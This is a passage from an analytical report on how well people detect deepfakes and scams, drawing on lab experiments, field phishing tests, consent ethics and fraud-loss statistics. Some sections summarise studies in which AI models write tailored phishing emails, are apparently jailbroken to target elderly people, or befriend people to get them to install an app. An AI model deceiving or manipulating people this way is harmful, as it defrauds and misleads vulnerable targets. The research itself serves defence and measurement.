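In nearly all these experiments, participants knew that some items were fake. In Lewis and colleagues' study, viewers who were not warned were no more likely to notice anything unusual when one of their five videos was a deepfake than when all five were genuine. Of the viewers who were warned, only 21.6% identified the deepfake, and no other video, as fake.

Participants did somewhat better than guessing, although their overall success rate was close to the 20% expected from choosing one video at random. About 45% of them chose several videos, which automatically counted as a failure. Among those who chose only one, 39% chose the deepfake, about twice the rate expected by chance.

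The claim that the warning raised correct identification from 10.7% to 21.6% goes beyond the published article by Lewis and colleagues, which gives only the second figure. The unwarned viewers also answered a different question, about whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary, so comparing the groups would mix the effect of the warning with the effect of the question.

Groh and colleagues' experiments have the same difficulty but give figures for both fake and genuine videos. They used real and fabricated speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Participants who were asked directly whether a speech was fabricated identified 72% of the deepfake videos with computer-generated voices and wrongly flagged 14% of the real ones. In another experiment, 200 people watched, heard or read speeches from the same collection and wrote down what came to mind. Only 32% of the responses to deepfake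 videos expressed any suspicion, compared with 6% of the responses to real ones.

These rates imply that sensitivity fell from about 1.7 to 1.1 and the criterion rose from about 0.2 to 1.0. People who weren't looking for fakes were less able to tell them from real material, but the larger change was that they needed much stronger evidence before they said anything. The true difference may be smaller, because some people probably had doubts they didn't write down.

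People also tend to give a test more attention than they give a social media feed. Pavão's participants spent an average of 7.3 seconds on each image, and their quick answers were barely better than guesses. Slower answers were more often right, although this could be because careful people take longer. *As Good as a Coin Toss* imitated a news feed, and its 1,276 participants averaged only 51% accuracy. But it left out captions, comments and the chance to look up the source, which people can use in daily life.

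### When fakes are rare

Most experiments show equal numbers of fake and genuine items, but fakes are usually a small minority in daily life. The share of flagged items that are really fake is

H × b / [H × b + F × (1 − b)]

where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate and b is the base rate. Lewis and colleagues use the same formula to analyse content warnings.

Suppose a person catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 50% of genuine items, roughly the rates in Singapore's phishing test. The table shows the results when this person judges 1,000 items.

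| Base rate | Fakes flagged | Genuine items flagged | Share of flagged items that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 250 | 62% |
| 20% | 160 | 400 | 29% |
| 2% | 16 | 490 | 3% |

When 2% of items are fake, an item the person flags has only about a 3% chance of being fake. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 50% to below 1.6% for most flagged items to be fake. At this base rate, even the unprompted viewers in Groh and colleagues' experiment, who seldom voiced suspicion, would be right only about one time in ten when they did.

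The calculation assumes that people's hit and false-alarm rates stay the same when fakes become rarer. Groh and colleagues tested this with 1,006 participants. Each judged 20 speeches, of which either 4 or 16 were fabricated, without knowing the proportion. The proportion had no statistically significant effect on overall accuracy, but when fabrications were common, accuracy was about 7 points higher on real speeches and 6 points lower on fabricated ones.

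Participants were more suspicious of any given speech when fabrications were rare. They may have expected roughly equal numbers of real and fabricated speeches and answered accordingly. If so, their false-alarm rate in the test will be too high, because they wouldn't expect the same of their own messages. The experiment also can't show what happens over weeks in which someone meets one fake in 50 items, or one in 1,000, and might stop looking for them.

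### Does training improve judgement or only raise suspicion?

There is some evidence for critics' worry that media-literacy training teaches people to distrust everything. Lewis and colleagues cite an experiment by Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in which a general warning that deepfakes exist made people more likely to disbelieve both fake and real videos. In Groh and colleagues' unprompted experiment, seeing an obvious deepfake first raised participants' rate of suspicion by 6 points for real speeches and 7 points for fabricated ones, though the second increase was not quite statistically significant.

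The same objection applies to some apparent successes. Groh and colleagues describe an experiment with 94 people in which media-literacy training raised accuracy by 24 points. The experiment used 25 deepfakes and only 4 real videos, so a person who called every video fake would have scored 86%. The training could have produced the whole gain just by making people more suspicious.

Other training has made people both more suspicious and more skilled. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) raised accuracy on AI-generated faces by nearly 20 points, while accuracy on real faces fell by 5. By signal detection theory, that fall is small enough to be encouraging. Suppose people start out like Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' students, judging 50% of fakes and 75% of genuine videos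 correctly, and training raises the first figure to 70%. If training only made them more suspicious, their accuracy on genuine videos would fall to about 56%. If it fell only to 70%, their sensitivity would have risen from about 0.7 to 1.0.

Kamali and colleagues tested whether training could avoid even the smaller drawback. Their participants, 32 intelligence analysts working for the United States government, each judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute training session and judged 40 more. The trainer pointed out flaws such as malformed hands, impossible shadows and plastic-looking skin, and warned against relying on any single clue. Half of the analysts saw the two sets of images in the opposite order from the rest, so that the gain couldn't come from an easier second set.

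Training raised accuracy by 9 points from a baseline of 72%. Accuracy on real images rose by 14 points, which implies a gain of about 4 points on AI-generated ones. Greater suspicion can't explain this result, because it would have lowered accuracy on real images. This is good evidence against the claim that training necessarily makes people more distrustful, especially since the session used 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones.

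It is weaker evidence of how much training would help the public. The confidence interval for real images runs from about 1 to 28 points. There was no untrained control group, so practice could explain some of the gain, although Groh and colleagues found little sign that people improve without feedback. The analysts also judge information for a living, and they took the second test immediately after the lesson.

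Cheaper and broader programmes have done less well. Kamali and colleagues cite work by Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2023), who found no significant improvement from written checklists of visual cues without examples or feedback. They also cite an evaluation of Facebook's tips for spotting false news, in which Americans became better at telling true headlines from false ones but the effect didn't last. To know whether a campaign had worked, a government would therefore need to test people again some months later.

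### Judging together

People outside a laboratory can also consult each other. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where members discuss whether images, videos and recordings are real. Some members post an item whose origin they know and challenge the others to work it out. After 12 hours, a bot publishes the community's verdict.

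The community was right about 206 of 285 such posts, or 72%. It recognised 80% of the AI-generated items and 67% of the real ones, so it leaned towards answering "AI", unlike most participants in experiments. Individual comments that gave a reason were right 66% of the time. The group therefore did modestly better than individual commenters, and its members had chosen to spend their free time judging such posts.

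The community also grew more suspicious over the year. The odds that it would mistake a real item for AI rose by about 16% a month, while its ability to catch AI-generated items improved at a similar pace. Overall accuracy didn't change significantly.

Groups do well partly because one member's discovery can settle the matter for everybody. Only 4% of individual comments cited an outside source, such as the original photograph, but 21% of the bot's summaries of the discussions did. This is probably not just because each summary covers many comments, since visual details were no more common in the summaries than in single comments.

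Groups can also do better than individuals without discussion. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, had 200 people rate videos on their own, with about six ratings for each video. Individuals were right 74% of the time on one set of videos and 78% on another. When the researchers combined the ratings, giving more weight to people who had done well on other videos, accuracy rose to 89% and 93%.

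Majority voting works because people make different mistakes. If five people are each right 74% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right about 89% of the time. When an item fools most people, voting lowers accuracy. On Pavão's most deceptive image, which 26% of people judged correctly, a majority of five would be right only about 11% of the time. A search for the source could still expose such an image, so a community that checks sources has an advantage over one that only votes.

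Tests of isolated individuals don't measure either of these strengths. They may still be a fair model of a scam call, where the target must decide alone unless they hang up and ask someone.

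## Field tests with simulated scams

In a field test, researchers send a harmless imitation scam to someone's own phone or inbox, without warning them at the time, and record whether the person ignores it, checks it, reports it or complies. The researchers take no money, and they usually reveal the test at once or at the end of the study. Unlike participants in most of the experiments, the people tested have not just been told to look for fakes.

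### A call from an invented government agency

*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023) tested 644 people with an average age of 86, all members of the Rush Memory and Aging Project, a long-running study of ageing in the Chicago area. In late 2021, the researchers contacted them by post, phone and email on behalf of a fictitious agency that claimed to have noticed unusual activity on the participants' benefits files. The caller was a live human agent.

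| Response by phone | People | Share of all 644 | Share of the 203 who spoke to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither answered nor called the agency | 441 | 68.5% | |
| Spoke to the agent but were sceptical | 97 | 15.1% | 48% |
| Spoke without scepticism or gave information | 106 | 16.4% | 52% |

About 12% of all participants gave personal information, and nearly 5% gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

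The 16.4% figure depends on how many people the agent reached as well as how many of them complied. If half as many people had answered the phone, the figure would have fallen to about 8% without anyone becoming more sceptical. Only 8 of the 223 people who also received emails clicked the link, so a study that used email alone would have made the group look much safer.

Not answering protects people against a phone scam, but it isn't necessarily a sign of good judgement. About 14% of those who had no contact with the agent had dementia, the same share as among those who complied, and more than the 4% among sceptics. Others may have been out. The researchers made no genuine call for comparison, so they couldn't tell people who screen out scams from people who would also have missed a real call about their benefits.

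Yu and colleagues expect real scammers to do better, because they impersonate real agencies and put more pressure on their targets. The participants were also mostly white and well educated, and their average age makes the result a poor estimate for everyone over 65.

### Ten phishing emails at a hospital system

Many employers already send simulated phishing emails to train their staff, which makes much larger studies possible. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight monthly rounds of these emails sent in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a large Californian healthcare provider. The organisation randomly assigned 19,789 employees to one of four kinds of training, which appeared when they clicked a link, or to a control group that saw only an error page.

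Training lowered the average click rate by 1.7 percentage points. How recently employees had completed a compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference. In over half of sessions, people spent at most ten seconds on the material that appeared after a click. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) reports an earlier 15-month trial at another organisation, in which 801 employees in the trained half clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the untrained half.

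The choice of email affected click rates far more than training did. At UC San Diego Health, 1.8% of recipients clicked on an email about an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. If an organisation sent the first email one year and the second the next, its click rate would rise 17-fold even if its staff hadn't changed.

The number of attempts also mattered. In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked, but by the end of the eighth month, 56% had clicked at least once. If everyone had been equally likely to fall for any given email, that share would have been roughly 65%. Some employees were therefore more susceptible than others, but the clicks didn't come from a small careless minority. Ho, Mirian and colleagues conclude that studies with one or a few messages very probably underestimate a population's susceptibility.

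### AI-written and human-written messages

Two studies compared tailored phishing emails written by AI with ones written by people. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested 101 volunteers recruited in and around universities. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. It also included generic emails written by AI and by people.

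| Test | Clicked on AI-written emails | Clicked on human-written emails |
|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, tailored | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues, tailored | 10% | 24% |
| Czybik and colleagues, generic | 4% | 4% |

Heiding and colleagues also found a click rate of 56% for AI-written emails that a person had checked and could edit, and 12% for an ordinary scam email. They concluded that AI performed on a par with human experts. But each group had only about 25 people, so the difference between AI and the experts has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. The experts also sent everyone in their group the same email, while the AI wrote a different one for each recipient. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), gives the same click rates, from an experiment in 2024.

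In the German study, the human author's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. However, a single security researcher wrote all 100 of the tailored human emails, and Czybik and colleagues used AI models weaker than the best commercial ones. Another writer or a newer model could have reversed the result. AI also had the advantage of scale, and its tailored emails caught 330 people, while the human author's caught 24.

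The German study probably overstates the benefit of tailoring. Czybik and colleagues report that the click rate for tailored AI emails was almost three times the rate for generic ones. But everyone who received a tailored email had some public information online, while most recipients of the generic emails had none. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who did have public information, and about 6% of them clicked. The click rate for tailored emails was about two-thirds higher than the rate in this more similar group.

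The gap between the 54% for Heiding and colleagues' volunteers and the 10% for the German employees also can't be attributed to gullibility alone. The volunteers had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, so they had some reason to click. The university had told its employees a week earlier that a phishing exercise was coming and that they should delete anything suspicious.

In a later study of older people, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked on a link. With so few participants, the true rate for similar volunteers could plausibly be from about 6% to 18%. The study had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether AI makes scams against older people more effective.

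Heiding and Lermen think their figure may be too low, because the volunteers knew they were in a study about email and received several messages within a few days. One volunteer who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, would recently have lost money in a real scam if the bank had not declined the transaction.

### Conversations and calls run by AI

Some scammers spend weeks winning a target's trust before they ask for anything. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, imitated this stage with 22 people, who each texted two partners for a week. Participants believed that both partners were human, but one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. Ten participants (46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the human. Participants also reported greater trust in the AI.

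The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle app, so some participants may just have found the productivity app more useful. The human partners had only six hours of training and lacked a professional scammer's experience. Participants had also agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can stop replying. The experiment is good evidence that an AI can keep up a convincing friendship for a week, but weak evidence of how many strangers it could defraud.

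AI can also make scam calls. *Can You Tell It's AI?* describes controlled experiments by Figueiredo and colleagues in which an automated caller obtained sensitive information at substantial rates. These experiments show that the technology works, but people may guard their information less carefully in a study than in daily life. Yu and colleagues' field test used a human caller, and the phishing trials used only text, so their results don't show how people would respond to a relative's cloned voice.

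### Do surveys and tests predict what people do?

The most direct check is to compare people's behaviour in a field test with their own answers or scores. Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues did this with 182 adults aged 18 to 90 in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* (2024). Over 30 days, participants received 60 simulated phishing emails without knowing the researchers had sent them. In a later laboratory test, they rated 40 emails, half of them phishing, from "definitely safe" to "definitely suspicious".

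People with higher sensitivity (d′) in the laboratory were less susceptible in daily life, but the correlation was only −0.21. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to −0.35, so the link could be anywhere from negligible to moderate. At a correlation of −0.21, if two people were chosen at random, the one with the higher d′ would be the less susceptible one about 57% of the time.

The field test's scoring may have hidden part of the link. Participants got one point for opening at least one email, one for clicking at least one link and one for submitting information at least once. Someone who clicked once got the same score as someone who clicked thirty times, and opening an email isn't much of a mistake. If reliability were 0.7 for the laboratory test and 0.4 for the field score, the true correlation would be about −0.40. Even then, the laboratory test would be a poor guide to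 which individuals were at risk.

Older participants did worse both in the laboratory and in daily life. But in Ofcom's survey, people over 65 gave the safest responses to a mock scam email. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the samples came from different countries and Ofcom used only one email. Still, a government that directed its training to the groups with the lowest survey scores might miss the people most susceptible in practice.

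Asking people about past fraud didn't identify who would comply with Yu and colleagues' fictitious agency. About 7% of those who complied said they had been victims of fraud, compared with 13% of the sceptics and 8% of those who had no contact with the agent. These differences could easily be due to chance. Scores on a scale of scam awareness were more informative, as people who complied scored about half a standard deviation lower than those who had no contact.

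In *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018), students who reported knowing more about phishing were more likely to fall for a simulated phishing email. The researchers had no convincing explanation for this result and didn't know whether it would replicate. They asked about knowledge only after the test, so some students may have learned about phishing by falling for it. To test whether people's opinion of themselves predicts their behaviour, researchers should therefore ask for that opinion first, then wait long enough before the simulated scam that the questions don't put people on guard.

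### From a click to a loss

Most phishing trials count a click as a failure, but a person who clicks can still stop before any harm occurs. In the first test in *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (2023), 26% of employees clicked the link and 17% entered their data, so about a third of those who clicked went no further. Nine employees asked the internal support team whether the email was a phishing attempt. In a real attack, one such question could prompt a warning to the whole company, a benefit that the click rate does not measure.

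Field tests can also bypass technical defences. UC San Diego Health and TU Braunschweig both set their email systems to let the simulated messages through, so the click rates describe what people do once a message has arrived. This may have made little difference at TU Braunschweig, where the university's commercial spam filter flagged only one of 3,949 simulated emails that Czybik and colleagues tested on it.

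Even the record of what people did can be inaccurate or incomplete. Ho, Mirian and colleagues had to remove clicks made by Microsoft's automatic scanning software. Yu and colleagues counted 246 visits to their fictitious agency's website but could link them to only 20 participants. In Heiding and colleagues' first study, 41 of the 101 volunteers neither clicked nor claimed their reward within a week, and some may never have read the email.

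Hospital employees, university staff and volunteers also aren't representative of a whole country's population. Many employees have had security training and can ask a support team for help. People who get a suspicious call at home usually have no such team to ask. Employees may also be less careful with a work account than with their own savings.

Repeated tests create another problem because people learn to recognise them. One simulated email in the 2018 university study caused such a commotion that students may have been more alert in a later round. At TU Braunschweig, the generic human-written email closely resembled ones from earlier exercises. Its click rate was 4.1%, compared with 5.3% and 7.0% in two exercises in 2024. Employees may have become better at avoiding phishing or may have recognised the exercise. New messages avoid this problem, but unless researchers can rate how hard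 each one is to recognise as a scam, a change in the click rate could come from the messages rather than from any change in people's behaviour.

### Consent and harm

Researchers normally explain a study before people agree to take part. In a field test, a full explanation would put participants on guard, so each of these studies withheld some information.

| Study | What participants knew beforehand | What happened afterwards |
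|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | They had joined a study of ageing but had not agreed to this test | The researchers planned a debriefing, which the pandemic disrupted |
| Ho, Mirian and colleagues | Their employer sent simulated phishing, at times it did not announce | Employees in the training groups saw a training page if they clicked |
| Czybik and colleagues | A phishing exercise was coming, and they could not opt out | Those who clicked saw an explanation, and everyone received a closing message |
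| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | They would receive targeted marketing emails | They received a full debriefing |
| Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues | The study was about how well they "understand themselves and others" | They received a debriefing and could withdraw their data |

Ethics boards often accept deception if the risk is small, the study would not work without it and participants learn the truth afterwards. The last condition is not always met. Yu and colleagues had not finished debriefing participants when they published their results, almost two years after the calls. Some of the 644 participants, 82 of whom had dementia, may have kept worrying about their benefits in the meantime. At UC San Diego Health, members of the control group who clicked the link saw only an error page, so they may never have learned that they had failed a test.

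Longer deceptions are more likely to distress participants. Gressel and colleagues screened participants for severe distress, reviewed the chats twice a day and had rules for stopping them. They reported no adverse events, but one participant described the AI's company as "almost addictive", and the debriefing had to reveal that this companion did not exist. A test with a relative's cloned voice could be even more upsetting, since participants might briefly believe that someone they love is in danger.

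Researchers also have to decide whom to impersonate. Inventing an organisation protects the reputation of real ones but makes the scam less convincing. Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues used equal numbers of emails posing as real and fictitious organisations. If a test imitates a real bank, participants may later distrust the bank's genuine messages or call it in large numbers. The bank should at least agree to the test beforehand and know what to tell customers who call.

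More realistic tests can also intrude on employees' privacy. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) describes a hypothetical university where administrators find their phishing tests too simple, so engineers train a language model on staff emails. The new test might better predict how staff would respond to real attacks, but employees could reasonably object more to this use of their emails than to the test.

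### Agreeing in advance to a test at an unknown time

A national study could avoid much of the deception by asking for consent in general terms. Volunteers would agree that they may receive harmless imitation scams by phone, text or email in the next year, without knowing when they would come or what they would look like. They could leave the study at any time. The researchers would reveal each test soon after it ended and would never store passwords or bank details.

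Advance notice would probably make people more careful. Czybik and colleagues cite an experiment by Baillon and colleagues in which people clicked more often when nobody had warned them. This effect should weaken over time, and researchers could measure the change by testing a random half of the volunteers after two weeks and the rest after ten months. If more people complied after ten months, the later figure would probably be closer to normal behaviour. If both groups complied at the same rate, the warning might have had little effect, or its effect might have lasted the full ten months.

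Recruitment could be harder. In interviews for *Engaging Community-Dwelling Older Adults in Research*, a community coordinator said that fear of scams was probably hurting recruitment, and older participants described their own wariness of calls and emails. Telling people exactly when to expect a call helped to some extent. An invitation to join a study of scams could easily look like a scam, so researchers running a national study could tell people when to expect the invitation while keeping the time of the test secret. They could also ask those who decline a few survey questions, to see how they differ from those who accept. The answers would give only a rough idea of how those people would respond to a scam, because survey answers predict behaviour poorly.

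Such a study should also include genuine requests, like a reminder from a real public body to confirm an appointment, so that ignoring every message doesn't count as success. Volunteers would need clear advice to treat every suspicious message as a real scam, because someone who assumes a scam is part of the test might play along with a criminal.

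## Victim surveys, crime reports and recorded losses

Nobody loses money in a field test, so data on the cost of real scams comes from three other sources: surveys of a sample of the population, victims' reports to police or regulators, and the records of banks, payment apps and online platforms. Their totals can differ widely. For 2025, Americans reported $15.9 billion in fraud losses to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, while scam losses estimated from a survey were about $68 billion.

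### Who is missing from each source

| Source | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|
| Victim survey | People who never realised, have forgotten or won't say, and usually businesses |
| Reports to police or regulators | Victims who told nobody, or told only their bank |
| Bank and platform records | Payments that nobody questioned, and money that left by another route, such as cash |

Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), the survey behind the $68 billion estimate, also asked where victims had turned for help. They told a bank in 55% of cases, a payment app in 25%, state or local police in 18%, and the FTC or federal law enforcement in 13%. American banks should therefore know of about four times as many scams as the federal authorities. But each bank sees only its own customers, and companies are reluctant to share what they know. FTC (2025), a report to Congress on older consumers, describes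 a working group in which banks and telephone companies couldn't agree on what data to share about text messages that impersonate banks. The federal government's work is fragmented too, with at least 13 agencies working against scams largely independently, according to GAO's *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams* (2026), testimony by Congress's audit office.

The Crime Survey for England and Wales asks residents about fraud whether or not they reported it to the police, while Singapore's police totals include only the cases the police learn about. British banks publish joint figures that separate payments the customer authorised from those a criminal made without the customer's consent. This separation is useful because a customer whose card number was stolen may not have been deceived.

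### Fifteen million victims

Gallup surveyed 5,173 US adults in January and February 2026. It asked whether, during 2025, they or someone in their household had been "deceived by a scammer into losing money or providing access to a financial account". It told respondents to exclude identity theft and card fraud unless someone had personally tricked the victim. About 6%, or roughly 15 million people, said they had lost money themselves. Gallup multiplied the share of victims by the adult population and by the victims' average loss of $4,371 to estimate total losses of $68 billion.

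The 95% confidence interval for total losses is wide, from $33 billion to $114 billion, because a few large losses dominate the total. The median loss was $500, and if every victim had lost that much, the total would be about $7.5 billion. Each respondent represents roughly 52,000 adults, so one person who lost $100,000 adds about $5 billion to the national estimate. A repeat of the survey could easily show losses falling by a third even if actual losses had not changed. The share of adults who lost money is much steadier, with a margin of error below one percentage point, and would be a better figure to track from year to year.

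Memory errors can also distort survey estimates. About 24% of adults told Gallup that a scammer had tricked them out of money at some point in their adult lives. If everyone had a 5.8% chance of this each year, the share would reach 24% in only about five years. Scams may have become much more common recently, the same people may fall for them repeatedly, or people may forget small losses from long ago. Some respondents may also have dated an older loss to 2025. If 1% of the adults who lost nothing that year made this mistake, they would wrongly add about 2.5 million people to the victim count.

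Other factors lower the survey's estimate. Gallup asked only about the costliest scam in each household, and some victims are too ashamed to tell an interviewer or fill in a form.

Definitions matter as much in these surveys as in questions about confidence. *Americans are inundated with suspected scams* (Thomson-DeVeaux, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about three in ten adults had lost money or personal information to scams. *4 in 10 Older Americans Have Lost Money to Fraud* (AARP, 2026) gives a figure of 38%, which also includes people whose sensitive information someone obtained and used fraudulently. These are lifetime figures, so they aren't comparable with Gallup's 6%, which covers a single year.

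### From reported losses to actual losses

The FTC's database received 3 million fraud reports for 2025, according to the agency's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). The database combines reports from the public with those from nearly 180 other sources, including the FBI, so adding the FBI's total to the FTC's would count some losses twice.

Gallup's estimate is about four times the FTC's total, or between two and seven times given the confidence interval. Victims are more likely to report large losses. They reported 3% of scams that cost less than $125 to the FTC or federal law enforcement, 11% of those between $125 and $1,999, and 20% of those of $2,000 or more, so the FTC's total can equal 23% of Gallup's estimate even though victims reported only 13% of scams to federal authorities.

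The FTC has also used its own records to estimate unreported losses. For 2024, when people reported losing $12.8 billion, its estimates ranged from $31.3 billion to $195.9 billion, with nearly all of the difference due to one assumption.

| Loss per victim | Reported in 2024 | Estimate if victims report 6.7% of the largest losses | Estimate if they report all of the largest losses |
|---|---|---|---|
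| Under $1,000 | $0.15 billion | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $0.8 billion | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | $176 billion | $12 billion |
| Total | $12.8 billion | $196 billion | $31 billion |

Both estimates assume that victims report 2% of losses under $1,000 and 6.7% of those between $1,000 and $10,000. These rates come from a study that compared the customers named in nine FTC cases with the people who had complained about the same companies. None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, so the study can't show how often people report losses that large, which make up 93% of the money reported lost.

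Gallup's 20% reporting rate for losses of $2,000 or more is a rough guide. If it held for the largest losses, the total for 2024 would be about $79 billion, close to Gallup's estimate for 2025. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because just 59 of Gallup's respondents described a scam that someone had reported to federal authorities, and people may say they reported a scam when they didn't.

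Under-reporting varies over time, which can distort trends. The FTC cites research by Grosz and Raval, who found that a redesign of its reporting website substantially increased reports, particularly from older people. Refunding victims could also increase reporting. Of Gallup's respondents who said the victim hadn't reported the scam, 75% said one factor was that the victim didn't expect reporting to help get the money back. If a country began to refund victims, reported fraud might rise even as the country became better at limiting the harm.

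Reported totals also depend heavily on a small number of people. Between 2020 and 2024, the losses that Americans aged 60 and over reported to the FTC quadrupled, from about $600 million to $2.4 billion, while the number of reports with a loss rose by only 59%. In 2024, about 5,000 people who had each lost more than $100,000 accounted for 68% of the money. The total rose again in 2025, to $3 billion (Rijo, 2026: *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*). These losses are serious, but their total is a poor measure of how well a typical 70-year-old handles a suspicious call.

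Older people were less likely than younger adults to report losing money in 2024, although their median loss was higher. About 74% of their fraud reports involved no loss. They may be better at avoiding loss, or more willing to report a scam that failed. The FTC's data can't separate these explanations.

### Counting the scams that used AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) first included a section on AI in its 2025 annual report. IC3 attributed 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses to AI, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. In Gallup's survey, victims or members of their households said that 12% of scams involved AI or a deepfake.

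Differences in how the two organisations collect information could explain much of the gap. The FBI's figure covers complaints that mentioned AI, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, whereas Gallup asked every respondent who reported a scam whether AI had played a part. A direct question will prompt some people to mention AI when they would not otherwise have thought of it. The FBI also receives complaints about data breaches and attacks on companies, which Gallup left out.

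Neither figure measures how often scammers use AI. A victim can't tell whether a chatbot wrote a fluent email, and someone who falls for a cloned voice may never learn that it was cloned. The FBI acknowledges that its count may be too low. Victims can also wrongly blame AI for the work of a skilled human impersonator, which may be less embarrassing than admitting that a human caller fooled them.

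AI is also a feature of scams rather than a type of scam, so it isn't on IC3's list of the ten costliest crime types of 2025. A category with $893 million in losses would have come sixth, between romance scams and government impersonation. A call that uses a cloned voice to impersonate an official would normally count as government impersonation, and if the victim doesn't mention the cloned voice, the statistics won't show that AI was used.

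Even the complaints that mention AI are hard to interpret. Their average loss was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. This gap may at least partly reflect the types of scam involved, because investment scams, which tend to be expensive with or without AI, made up 71% of the AI-related losses and about 41% of losses overall.

Correcting for under-reporting doesn't account for victims who don't notice that AI was used. The Consumer Federation of America estimated that AI-enabled fraud cost $6.3 billion in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). This is about seven times the FBI's figure. The federation's estimates for all online crime and for cryptocurrency losses are also about seven times the reported amounts, so it seems to have applied one multiplier to all three. It seems very likely that victims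 overlook AI more often than they overlook cryptocurrency, in which case the multiplier for AI should be larger.

### What a loss total is made of

A country's losses depend on scammers, the public, banks and police at once. A simple formula separates their effects:

loss per adult = scam contacts per adult × chance of engaging × chance of paying once engaged × average amount not recovered

Engaging means replying, clicking or staying on the line. The formula holds exactly if each term comes from national totals. For example, the chance of engaging would be the number of engagements divided by the number of contacts.

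The figures below are invented, but they start from 6 payments per 100 adults and a loss of $240 per adult, which is close to Gallup's results.

| | Starting point | Contacts double, engagement halves | Banks block half of payments | Banks block half of payments, engagement rises by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts per adult per year | 300 | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| Chance of engaging | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
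| Chance of paying once engaged | 5% | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Average amount not recovered | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Loss per adult | $240 | $240 | $120 | $180 |
| Loss per contact | $0.80 | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.60 |

When contacts double and engagement halves, the loss per adult stays at $240, so someone who looked only at the total would miss that people had become twice as good at ignoring scams. When banks block half of the payments, losses halve even though people respond to scammers exactly as before. If banks improve while people become more gullible, losses can still fall by a quarter.

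A lower response rate doesn't prove that people have become better at resisting scams either. If scammers doubled their output by adding crude messages that everyone ignores, the average response rate would halve even if people reacted to each kind of message as before.

Nobody has good national figures for every term. In Gallup's survey, 41% of adults said scammers had tried to reach them at least daily in 2025, while Thomson-DeVeaux reports 58% in the AP-NORC poll of February 2026. Both figures cover only contacts that people suspected, so they miss the most convincing ones. Self-reported sightings of deepfakes have the same problem. Contact figures also fit poorly with scams in which the victim goes to the scammer, such as the 17% or so in Gallup's survey that began with a purchase on a website. The chance that someone engages is even harder to estimate, because response rates in field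 tests vary so much with the message.

There is better evidence that institutions can reduce losses after a victim has been fooled. In 2024, an FBI team asked banks to freeze payments in 2,651 incidents, and the banks froze $469 million of the $651.5 million involved, or 72%. The FBI has also warned more than 8,000 people who were in the middle of cryptocurrency investment scams, which it says reduced losses by over $500 million. Neither result required the public to get better at recognising scams before they began.

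Whether a loss figure reflects such efforts depends on what it counts. Gallup asked how much victims had originally lost, including any money they later got back. Its total would therefore fall if banks blocked more payments, but not if they recovered more money afterwards. To estimate the last term of the formula, a survey would also have to ask how much victims recovered. In two-thirds of the scams in Gallup's survey, the victim recovered nothing.

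### A poor measure of skill, a better measure of resilience

Banks and police also influence losses, so losses are a flawed measure of whether the public is getting better at recognising scams. A fall in losses like Singapore's in the first half of 2026 can't show that a public education campaign worked. A randomised trial could compare the later losses of trained and untrained people, but it would have to be very large, because few people lose money in any one year.

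Loss data are useful for measuring whether a society protects its members because, unlike a skill test, they capture the effect of a bank that stops a fraudulent transfer, a relative who intervenes or a telephone company that blocks a scam call.

Total losses still need to be adjusted for the threat. Bernardi and colleagues' definition of adaptation holds the threat constant, and dividing losses by the number of contacts is a crude way to do the same. In the invented example, contacts double while total losses stay flat, so the loss per contact halves. If the additional scams are as convincing as the old ones, that society has become considerably more resilient.

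### Harm that costs no money

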